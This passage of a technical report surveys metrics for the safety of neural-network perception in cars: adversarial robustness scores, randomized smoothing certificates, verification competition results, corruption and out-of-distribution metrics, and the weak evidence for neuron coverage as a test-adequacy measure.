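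The gap can be large when the network obscures the information that the attack relies on. Many attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient nearly zero, random or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. The attack then fails, and the network looks more robust than it is.

Later tests have repeatedly lowered published scores for this reason. As Talluri recounts in *AUTO-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein combined four attacks that need no tuning into a suite called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack became the standard, but Guo and colleagues later built an attack that was stronger against 16 of 20 defences. Diffusion-based purification, in which a generative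 model cleans each image before the network sees it, also seemed robust until Kassis and colleagues computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Talluri, an independent researcher, summarises these results second-hand in a preprint that also presents a new testing framework, but the re-tests come from several groups and all found defences to be weaker than earlier tests had suggested.

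Any fixed set of attacks also covers only some kinds of change. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the evaluators counted the most damaging attack. A car maker who reports robust accuracy should name the attacks, the norm and ε, because the percentage means little without them. Even then, a better attack can make the percentage outdated although the detector has not changed.

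### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a certified radius for networks too large to analyse directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible L2 guarantee for the usual version with Gaussian noise. It certifies a new, "smoothed" classifier built around the original network, in these steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
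2. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of every copy.
3. Run the network on each copy. The most frequent answer is the answer of the smoothed classifier.
4. From the count, calculate a lower confidence limit *p* for the probability that the network gives this answer on a noisy copy.
5. If *p* is above 0.5, the certified L2 radius is *R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise give no certificate.

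Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) ≈ 1.96. The formula cautiously assumes that a single rival answer gets all the remaining probability. If the strongest rival answer has a probability of at most *q*, the radius is (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)], which can be larger.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions largely overlap, so the winning answer can lose only a limited share of its votes. The formula gives the distance from the original image at which the winning answer's share could, in the worst case, drop to one half.

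Suppose σ is 0.25 and the car's network reports a person in 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies. The 99.9% lower confidence limit is about 0.943, and Φ⁻¹(0.943) is about 1.58, so *R* = 0.25 × 1.58 ≈ 0.40. With at least 99.9% confidence, no change with an L2 size below 0.40 can make the smoothed classifier miss this person. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), which applies the same procedure, therefore calls its guarantees probabilistic. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only 0.80. More noise raises the possible radius but also obscures the person, so the network makes more mistakes.

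On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. A change of 0.5 spread evenly across them would alter each value by 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Brightening the whole image by ten steps, which most people would barely notice, gives an L2 size of about 15, or 30 times the certified radius. The certificate covers every change within the radius, including ones that nobody has thought of, but fog and dusk change an image by far more than that.

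Smoothing with Gaussian noise also certifies the same distance in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric versions that certify regions of other shapes, and negative results on what smoothing can achieve. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the network inside it, so to have the guarantee in practice, the car would have to run the network on many noisy copies of each image, ten times a second.

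### What verification can handle

Verification tools try to determine whether a network is robust by calculating limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer, for all permitted inputs at once. For example, a tiny network with one input *x* might compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.1) and report a person if the result is positive. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, the first term is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second is between 0.3 and 0.5. Subtracting these ranges gives a result between −0.1 and 0.3, which doesn't prove that the result is always positive, although its true value is always 0.1. The limits are loose because the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.

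Tools deal with this by dividing the problem, a method called branch and bound. If the verifier cuts the range of *x* into four equal pieces, the lower limit in each piece is 0.05, and the network provably reports a person throughout. Cutting each of five inputs into four gives 1,024 pieces, which are easy to check, but doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 values is infeasible. Tools therefore also split on whether individual neurons are active, and they use limits that track how each neuron depends on the input. Such limits would solve the tiny example without splitting.

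An annual competition compares the tools on common hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each task specifies a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool settles it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition has grown since 2025, when eight teams entered and the regular track had 16 sets of tasks instead of 24 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

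| Set of tasks in 2026 | Inputs to the network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins: remaining life of aircraft components | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Cersyve: safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| CORA: small images, short time limits | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100: small images in 100 classes | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
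| Challenging Certified Training: small images | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

The 94% overall rate depends heavily on which tasks the organisers included. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that a basic method could verify. In earlier runs, α,β-CROWN had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds on 18 of the 60 tasks in the certified-training set and had failed to settle another 18 within 1,000 seconds. The percentage therefore measures the tools' performance, not the share of inputs on which a network is robust.

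Verification of small networks has clearly improved. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and early attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. In 2026, three tools settled every task within a limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. One of the three, the second-placed Vibecheck, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

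Networks that process camera images are much harder to verify. Based on the 2023 competition, the National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. The 2026 tasks give little reason to revise that judgment. Only 18 of them use VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of those alter a single pixel. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The object detector is a reduced model for images 52 pixels square. One set of tasks covers camera movement, which matters for any vehicle, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

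#### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a tool proves robust at size ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Figures from Ladner and colleagues show how much accuracy networks can lose when developers train them to be easy to certify. The first two rows below use the same photographs in ten classes but different values of ε. The last column adds the unsettled cases to the certified ones.

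| Network and L∞ size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The standard network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than twice as many images with the wide network, so the wide network could still be more robust. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. A certification body that set a minimum certified accuracy would therefore also have to specify the verifier and the time limit.

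Anyone relying on a robustness proof also has to trust the verifier that produced it. In the regular track of a verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported verdict for α,β-CROWN, 58 and 94 for two established tools, and 955 for a new tool whose author blames a late bug. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and they would miss an error that all the tools share. Two sets of tasks built with known answers reduce this risk, and the organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that others can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a network deployed in a car will run with limited precision, and rounding can change its behaviour very close to a boundary.

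Verification is more directly useful for safety when the property concerns the controlled system. In the Cersyve tasks, a network serves as a certificate by marking certain states as safe. The tool must prove, for the entire range of states, that no marked state breaks the safety constraint and that the controlled system never leaves the marked set. Three tools settled all 12 tasks and found half the certificates to be wrong. A correct certificate rules out a hazard without relying on a statistical link between a score and accidents, provided that the equations for the system's motion are right. So far this works for simple control problems with two to six state variables, but not for a car that relies on a camera.

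### Ordinary variation

Developers usually measure robustness to weather, blur and sensor noise, which no attacker selects to be the worst case, by applying artificial corruptions to a test set and counting the errors. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes the best-known example, ImageNet-C, which contains 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five strengths each, for a total of 75 corruptions.

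Mean corruption error (mCE) summarises the results. For each type of corruption, the evaluator adds up the network's error rates at the five strengths and divides by the same sum for a reference network, AlexNet from 2012:

CE = Σ errors of the network / Σ errors of AlexNet.

The mean of these ratios over the 15 types is the mCE, and lower is better. Suppose a network has an average error of 30% in fog, where AlexNet has 60%, and 45% with sensor noise, where AlexNet has 90%. Both ratios and their mean are 0.5. Dividing by AlexNet's error compensates for some corruptions being harder than others, but the mCE does not show that the network errs 1.5 times as often in noise as in fog. A second network with ratios of 0.1 in noise and 0.9 in fog would have the same mCE but be a much worse choice where fog is common.

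The metric weights every corruption type equally, regardless of how often the car will encounter it, and does not account for which errors are dangerous. It also scores each image separately. A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, contains sequences in which an image gradually moves, tilts, blurs or gets brighter. Evaluators can use it to count how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next. This measure is more relevant to the car, because its brake depends on agreement among three successive images.

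#### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness replaces "does any damaging change exist?" with "how likely is one?". Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for an input *x* and a size γ as

PR(*x*, γ) = the probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*),

where *f* is the network and *x*′ is a randomly changed version of *x* that differs from it by at most γ. Someone has to choose the distribution of the changes. Averaging PR over the inputs expected in use gives a figure for the whole network.

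Average probabilistic robustness (PR) can rank networks in the opposite order from robust accuracy. Suppose two networks, A and B, both classify every unchanged image correctly. Network A has no adversarial examples for 90% of images, but for the other 10%, half of all random changes alter its answer. Network B has adversarial examples near every image, but only one in 10,000 random changes alters its answer. A has a robust accuracy of 90% and an average PR of 95%, while B has a robust accuracy of zero and an average PR of 99.99%. A is therefore more robust against an attacker, although B is more robust against random noise.

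Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety, and argues that in a benign environment the risk only needs to stay below an acceptable threshold. This is consistent with how IEC 61508 treats random hardware failure, but it assumes that the test distribution resembles real road conditions. For example, independent noise on each pixel will almost never produce the edge of a shadow across a pedestrian's legs, although such shadows are common on sunny days. Errors caused by these shadows may therefore be frequent on the road even if they have almost no probability under the test distribution.

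Another weakness of the definition is that it compares the network's answer for an altered image with its answer for the original image, not with the truth. If the detector misses a man in a dark coat in the original image and in every altered version, its probabilistic robustness for that image is 1. Developers can avoid this by reporting the metric only for images the network originally gets right or by comparing its answers with the true label.

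Simple sampling also takes many runs to measure very small probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in a million alters the answer, a tester needs to try about three million random changes to a single image without a failure. Zhao lists faster methods, including adaptive multi-level splitting. In this method, the tester generates random changes, keeps the 10% that come closest to altering the answer, generates new changes around those, and repeats. If it takes six such rounds to reach actual failures, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the test takes only a few thousand runs. However, the estimate can be badly off if the search settles in one region and misses others.

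Zhao's survey covers fifteen works from 2019 to 2024 that estimate metrics of this kind, nearly all for image classifiers. As of 2025 there was no common benchmark for comparing them. According to the survey, how to rigorously extend the results to system safety is an open research question.

### From artificial to natural change

Synthetic tests are useful to a safety engineer only if networks that do well on them also cope with natural change. In the main direct test of this, published in 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 synthetic and natural conditions, including newly collected photographs. Robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but did not close the gap in accuracy between the original and naturally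 changed images. These models are now old and none controlled a vehicle, so synthetic tests may still be useful for a modern pedestrian detector. But a developer who relies on mCE has to show that a better score means better performance under natural change for the detector and roads in question.

Noise and blur filters cannot reproduce some natural changes. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, one traffic-sign network classified 96.5% of German signs correctly, but 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese signs, even though the tests used only sign types that also occur in the German data. Its error rate was thus about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones. Adding fog to German signs would not have revealed this problem, because the signs themselves look different. The National Academies likewise note in discussing verification that simple image perturbations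 often cannot describe real shifts such as a change in the weather.

Generative models offer a way to test more realistic changes. One set of verification tasks in the competition attaches a generative network that has learned a particular distortion to a classifier of handwritten digits. The tool must prove that the classifier withstands every distortion within a certain range. The National Academies regard the underlying work as promising. However, the proof covers only distortions the generative network can produce, so its relevance to real conditions depends on how accurately the network reproduces them.

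Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, use an image generator to search for failures instead of proving their absence. They start from a requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate when a vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane, and from real images in which the system obeys it. The generator then changes something irrelevant to the requirement, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. In formal terms, if *N* is the network and Δ(*x*, *f*) is the image *x* with feature *f* changed, semantic robustness requires

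*N*(*x*) = *N*(Δ(*x*, *f*)) for every image *x* and every feature *f*.

SEFAR extends this condition to the requirement itself, so that the system must still obey it after the change.

A second model describes what the failing images have in common, and the search continues among images that fit that description. In the driving data, repainting the vehicle blue, green or teal consistently caused failures, and turning it into a truck caused the most. A detector of large rocks on Mars failed in a generated dust storm, a condition absent from its dataset. Engineers can act on such results more easily than on a list of altered pixels. The method is also more clearly connected to hazards than neuron coverage testing, which aims to activate as many neurons as possible. It does not yield a failure rate, because the search deliberately looks for failures and nobody knows how often the generated scenes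 occur. Some failures may also come from flaws in the generated images, so testers should reproduce the important ones with real objects, such as a blue truck.

### Unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognise inputs that a network cannot handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that an input can be unfamiliar because it is outside the system's operational design domain or because it is outside what the network has learned. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, so a car that meets one has left the conditions for which anyone claimed it was safe. A rare European sign may be inside the domain but missing from what the network has learned, because the developers collected too few training images of it.

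Unfamiliar inputs also have varied causes. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a software module that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. An OOD detector that catches blur may miss the temperature error, so a single score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on which ones the tester chose.

A typical detector gives each input a familiarity score, for example from the network's confidence or from the distance to the training data, and rejects inputs below a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate it with two metrics. AUROC is here the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) uses a specific threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs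 that the detector then also accepts. (Some papers count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, which changes the meaning of FPR95.)

Even a detector with a high AUROC can make frequent errors. If the familiarity scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 25%, which means that the detector accepts one unfamiliar image in four. It also rejects 5% of familiar images, which at ten images a second causes a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car could not brake or hand over to the driver at every alarm. Developers can lower the threshold, without changing the AUROC, until only one familiar image in 1,000 triggers an alarm. That still leaves 36 false alarms an hour, and the detector then accepts about 78% of unfamiliar images.

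Averages can hide an even worse failure. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar test images are easy to recognise as strange, such as cartoons or indoor scenes, and the other 10% show people lying in the road. The detector separates the easy images perfectly from the familiar ones but gives the images of people lying in the road the same range of scores as ordinary traffic. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, as before. Its FPR95 is only 9.5%, which looks much better than 25%. But it accepts as familiar 95% of the images with a person on the road, where a warning matters most. Reporting results separately for each kind of unfamiliar input would expose this failure, provided the test set included such images.

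Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from preventing errors. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) argues that the performance of neural networks falls gradually as inputs move away from the training data, sometimes at a rate similar to that of humans, rather than collapsing at a boundary. An OOD detector with perfect scores would therefore reject many images that the network gets right and accept some that it gets wrong. Lohn adds that detection is valuable mainly where the system has a safe mode to fall back on, such as handing control to a human, and that it loses value as automation increases. AUROC and FPR95 do not take account of what happens after a runtime monitor rejects an input, so evaluating a monitor requires metrics that do.

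### Positions on the four-step scale

Researchers have computed all these metrics on public models or data, which meets the first step of the scale. None of the work above links the metrics to failures of the complete system, as the third step requires.

| Metric | Step | Main evidence and main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under attack | 2 | Re-tests of more than 50 models; the re-tests lowered most scores |
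| Smallest damaging perturbation and CLEVER | 2 | Computable for public networks; attacks and sampling can both overestimate it |
| Certified radius and certified accuracy | 2 | Proofs for thousands of public tasks in 2026; only small changes or small networks |
| Mean corruption error | 2 | Standard public test set; weak link with natural change |
| Probabilistic robustness | 2 | Fifteen works on estimation; no common benchmark as of 2025 |
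| Semantic robustness | 2 | Failures found in driving and Mars data in 2026; no failure rate |
| AUROC and FPR95 for unfamiliar input | 2 | Widely computed; depend on the choice of unfamiliar inputs |

These metrics share a position, but their values mean different things. A certified radius is proven to hold for the network, either with certainty or with a stated probability, so that claim needs no further evidence. The proof concerns only pixel values, however, and whether a larger radius means fewer failures to brake has to be tested separately. Whether a lower mean corruption error means fewer failures has been partly tested, and the results transfer only weakly to natural photographs, which counts against moving that metric up. Probabilistic robustness is the easiest of these metrics to relate to a failure rate because it is already a probability, but the relation is only as good as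 the distribution of changes that the tester chose.

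## Metrics of test coverage

Unlike performance and robustness metrics, which measure a network, coverage metrics measure the tests that developers run on it. Developers list items to test, such as the lines of a program or the kinds of weather in which a car may drive, and coverage is the share of those items that at least one test has exercised. If ten thousand tests all show an adult crossing an empty street at noon, passing them provides little evidence of how the network will perform in other conditions.

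### Coverage in conventional software

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is stronger because the tests must take every outcome of every decision. Path coverage requires the tests to follow every route through the program. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes path coverage as the strongest of the three and one of the most resource-intensive.

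The aviation standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A decision is an expression that the program evaluates as true or false, and its conditions are the individual true-or-false parts. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Suppose an aircraft deploys its thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, if

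the lever is pulled AND (there is weight on the wheels OR the wheels are spinning).

Four of the eight possible combinations are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spinning. If the programmer had typed AND instead of OR, test 1 would fail. Two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, would achieve full branch coverage but miss the mistake.

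Aviation engineers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage to find code the tests never exercised. If they find any, a test or requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Coverage therefore serves as a check on the tests, and a high percentage is not a goal in itself. Experts disagree about how well coverage predicts the number of faults found. Yan and colleagues consider the link between code coverage and software quality well established, while *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that code coverage may not correlate with defect detection.

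### Counting neurons

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because every image passes through the same lines of multiplication and addition. Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed counting neurons. For a set of tests *T* and a threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test in *T*) / (all neurons).

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats this as the counterpart of statement coverage. As an example, take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and four neurons:

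*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*), *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*), *h*₃ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 4), *h*₄ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 12).

It reports a person if the score 7 − 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ is positive.

| Test (*a*, *b*) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (4, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y (5, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Z (1, 7) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 13 |

With a threshold of 0, test X covers two of the four neurons, Y adds none and Z adds *h*₂, so coverage is 75%. The main refinements, from the DeepGauge framework, also use each neuron's range of outputs in training. If that range was 0 to 5 for all four neurons, the results are as follows.

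| Metric | Items counted | Result for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Neurons with an output above 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 5 | Neurons with an output above 5 | 1 of 4 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 2 | Halves of the training ranges that contain an output | 6 of 8 |
| Boundary coverage | Regions above and below the training ranges that contain an output | 1 of 8 |
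| Strong activation coverage | Regions above the training ranges only | 1 of 4 |
| Top-*k* coverage, *k* = 1 | Neurons with the highest output in their layer for some test | 2 of 4 |

Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% here, since these neurons cannot produce an output below zero. More seriously, removing Y would not change any figure in the table, even though Y is the only input on which the network fails if all three show a person. A developer who kept only the tests that raised coverage would therefore discard Y, the test that revealed the fault.

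Other criteria consider many neurons together. Surprise adequacy compares the neuron outputs for a new input with those for the training data. One version divides the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) proposes four criteria modelled on MC/DC.

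Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage is a good measure of how comprehensive a set of tests is. The full standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons, and notes that networks can still fail on unusual inputs after coverage reaches 100%. Coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues scaled neuron outputs to run from 0 to 1 and measured coverage for sets of 100 unaltered images on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. A requirement of "90% neuron coverage" could therefore be trivial or unattainable, depending on the threshold.

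### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Early evidence for these metrics was that coverage rose when adversarial examples were added to a test set. This evidence is weak because adding tests can never lower coverage or the number of faults found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, argues that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that the criteria divide up, while natural images are sparse in it. It concludes that earlier work probably found faults because its algorithms searched for adversarial examples, not because coverage was high.

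Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness across 100 models. They trained 25 models on handwritten digits or small colour photographs, then retrained each one three times, using adversarial examples from a different attack each time. They compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, a measure of robustness, τ ranged from −0.29 to −0.16. A τ of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the two metrics rank about 65% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

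This comparison is not quite fair to neuron coverage, because it ranks models on one fixed test set, whereas the metric is meant to rank test sets. Dong and colleagues also checked whether retraining improved robustness more when the added examples raised coverage more. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-*k* coverage, which correlated negatively with the improvement on the photographs. This result is stronger evidence against neuron coverage, because testers look for faults in order to improve the network.

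Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two attack algorithms so that the altered images would also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They tested eight networks that classified digits, classified photographs or steered a car, and counted an image as a defect if the attack on it succeeded. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with defects in only two of the 64 combinations of attack, network and activation threshold, and a negative correlation in 33. Most of the correlations, positive or negative, were weak. The two strong ones, 0.75 and 0.76, came from one digit network. A similar digit network had correlations of −0.18 and −0.23 with the same attack and thresholds.

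The method partly explains this result. Optimizing for coverage as well as errors limits how far an algorithm can optimize for errors, and average attack success fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage increased. But the two aims would have conflicted less if high coverage reliably exposed faults.

The suites with higher coverage also tended to be worse in other ways, and in most combinations their images were less natural. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 300 images of digits, 30 of each digit, and raised coverage by about 40%, but the network then classified 45% of the images as an 8. They also examined images from two earlier coverage-guided tools, one of them DeepXplore. Many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answer, so they raised coverage without testing conditions a car could encounter.

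Yan and colleagues varied the training data instead, using eight models and three datasets. In each of ten steps, they added 250 coverage-raising images to the training set and retrained the model. Coverage rose, but robustness did not rise steadily with it. The correlations between the coverage criteria and 11 measures based on adversarial examples were all between −0.4 and 0.4. Models retrained on images from coverage-guided tools resisted the kinds of changes those tools make, such as blurring, but not gradient-based attacks. Models trained against gradient-based attacks were vulnerable to changes such as blurring. Coverage-guided tools may therefore find some faults that other tools miss, even though the coverage percentage is a poor guide to quality. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2022), a replication with nine models and four datasets,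 found that coverage-raising examples were no better than others for retraining. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also reports a weak correlation between coverage and robustness.

In nearly all this evidence, a fault means an adversarial example, and none of it includes failures of a complete system. Neuron coverage is therefore at step two of the four-step scale, like the robustness metrics. The case against moving it higher is stronger than it is for those metrics, because neuron coverage failed to predict faults even in the network alone, which is an easier test.

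### Repairs and newer metrics

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, in line with Goodhart's law, though they do not call the metric useless. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) try to improve it by focusing on the parts of the network that matter most to its decisions. They report that this helps in judging how varied a test set is.

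Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, is a more ambitious fix. It was designed to use the exact outputs of neurons and the correlations between them, without requiring a threshold. For each layer, NLC adds up the absolute variances and covariances of the neuron outputs and divides the total by the square of the number of neurons. It then sums the layer values. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed earlier criteria.

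Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a proper coverage criterion, because it has no maximum at which developers could stop testing, and adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had addressed this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the rest of the network has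 little effect on NLC.

Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues validated NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that ordinary test images were better tests than slightly perturbed ones that left the network's answers unchanged, and treated NLC's ranking them in that order as evidence for the metric. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of image on 101 mutants, which are networks with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 mutants and the perturbed ones 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking does not always hold.

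Kim and colleagues defend coverage in general by arguing that it need not equal the power to find faults. A test set of only unusual cases may find many faults while covering little, and good testing also needs ordinary cases. This is a reasonable objection to expecting a perfect correlation between coverage and faults found. But a certification body has no reason to require high coverage unless it makes missed faults less likely, and Kim and colleagues themselves recommend comparing coverage criteria on real or deliberately introduced faults. They note that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

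In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) suggest that neuron coverage failed because images of the same class activate similar neurons, so activating more of them isn't necessarily desirable. Their metric, the neuron coverage change rate, measures how much neuron outputs change when small random noise is added to an image. On each of two datasets, an ordinary network had a higher change rate than two adversarially trained ones. This is encouraging, but three networks per dataset are a much weaker test than the 100 models used by Dong and colleagues. The metric also measures the network's stability rather than the adequacy of the tests, so developers cannot use it to find what remains untested.

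Neither NLC nor the change rate has yet passed a test comparable to the one that neuron coverage failed. Input distribution coverage (Dola and colleagues, 2023), which ignores neurons, may have the best result among the successors. It uses a generative model to describe images by a few learned features, and counts which combinations of those features the tests contain. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for combining measures based on the network's structure with measures that do not depend on it. One practical reason is that developers often retrain networks and have to measure structural coverage again each time.

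### Operating conditions and requirements

Coverage of the operational design domain is based on conditions that people can name. Suppose the developers of the hypothetical car distinguish three kinds of light, four of weather, three of road and four of pedestrian. These give 144 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different categories, such as fog and a child pedestrian. Developers can see from a gap in this coverage what to test next, which they usually cannot see from an inactive neuron.

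The coverage percentage still depends on what the list includes. If the developers leave out wheelchair users, the tests can reach 100% coverage without including any. Testing a combination once also provides little information about how often the system fails on it.

The case for this kind of coverage rests more on reasoning than on measured correlations with accidents. Failures often occur under conditions that testers can name. For example, the traffic-sign network did worse on Chinese signs, and a list of conditions that included the country would have prompted someone to test for this. This shows that the choice of conditions matters, but it doesn't show that a car with 95% coverage is safer than one with 90%.

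Requirements-based testing starts from what the system must do. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, developed a method for networks that process images, which works as follows:

1. An expert writes a requirement in the form "If …, then the system shall …". An example is the rule, also used in SEFAR, against accelerating when a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane.
2. Software labels the training images with the terms in the first half of the requirement.
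3. The developers use the matching images to fine-tune an image generator, which then produces new scenes of the same kind.
4. The network processes these scenes, and every output that orders acceleration counts as a failure.

Fine-tuning is necessary because the unmodified generator put oncoming cars in the wrong place and shifted the camera. The example requirement is deliberately weaker than the Virginia traffic law it is based on, so any network that violates the requirement also violates the law. Mozumder and colleagues evaluated the method on 23 requirements across four datasets and report that the tests were realistic and varied and revealed faults.

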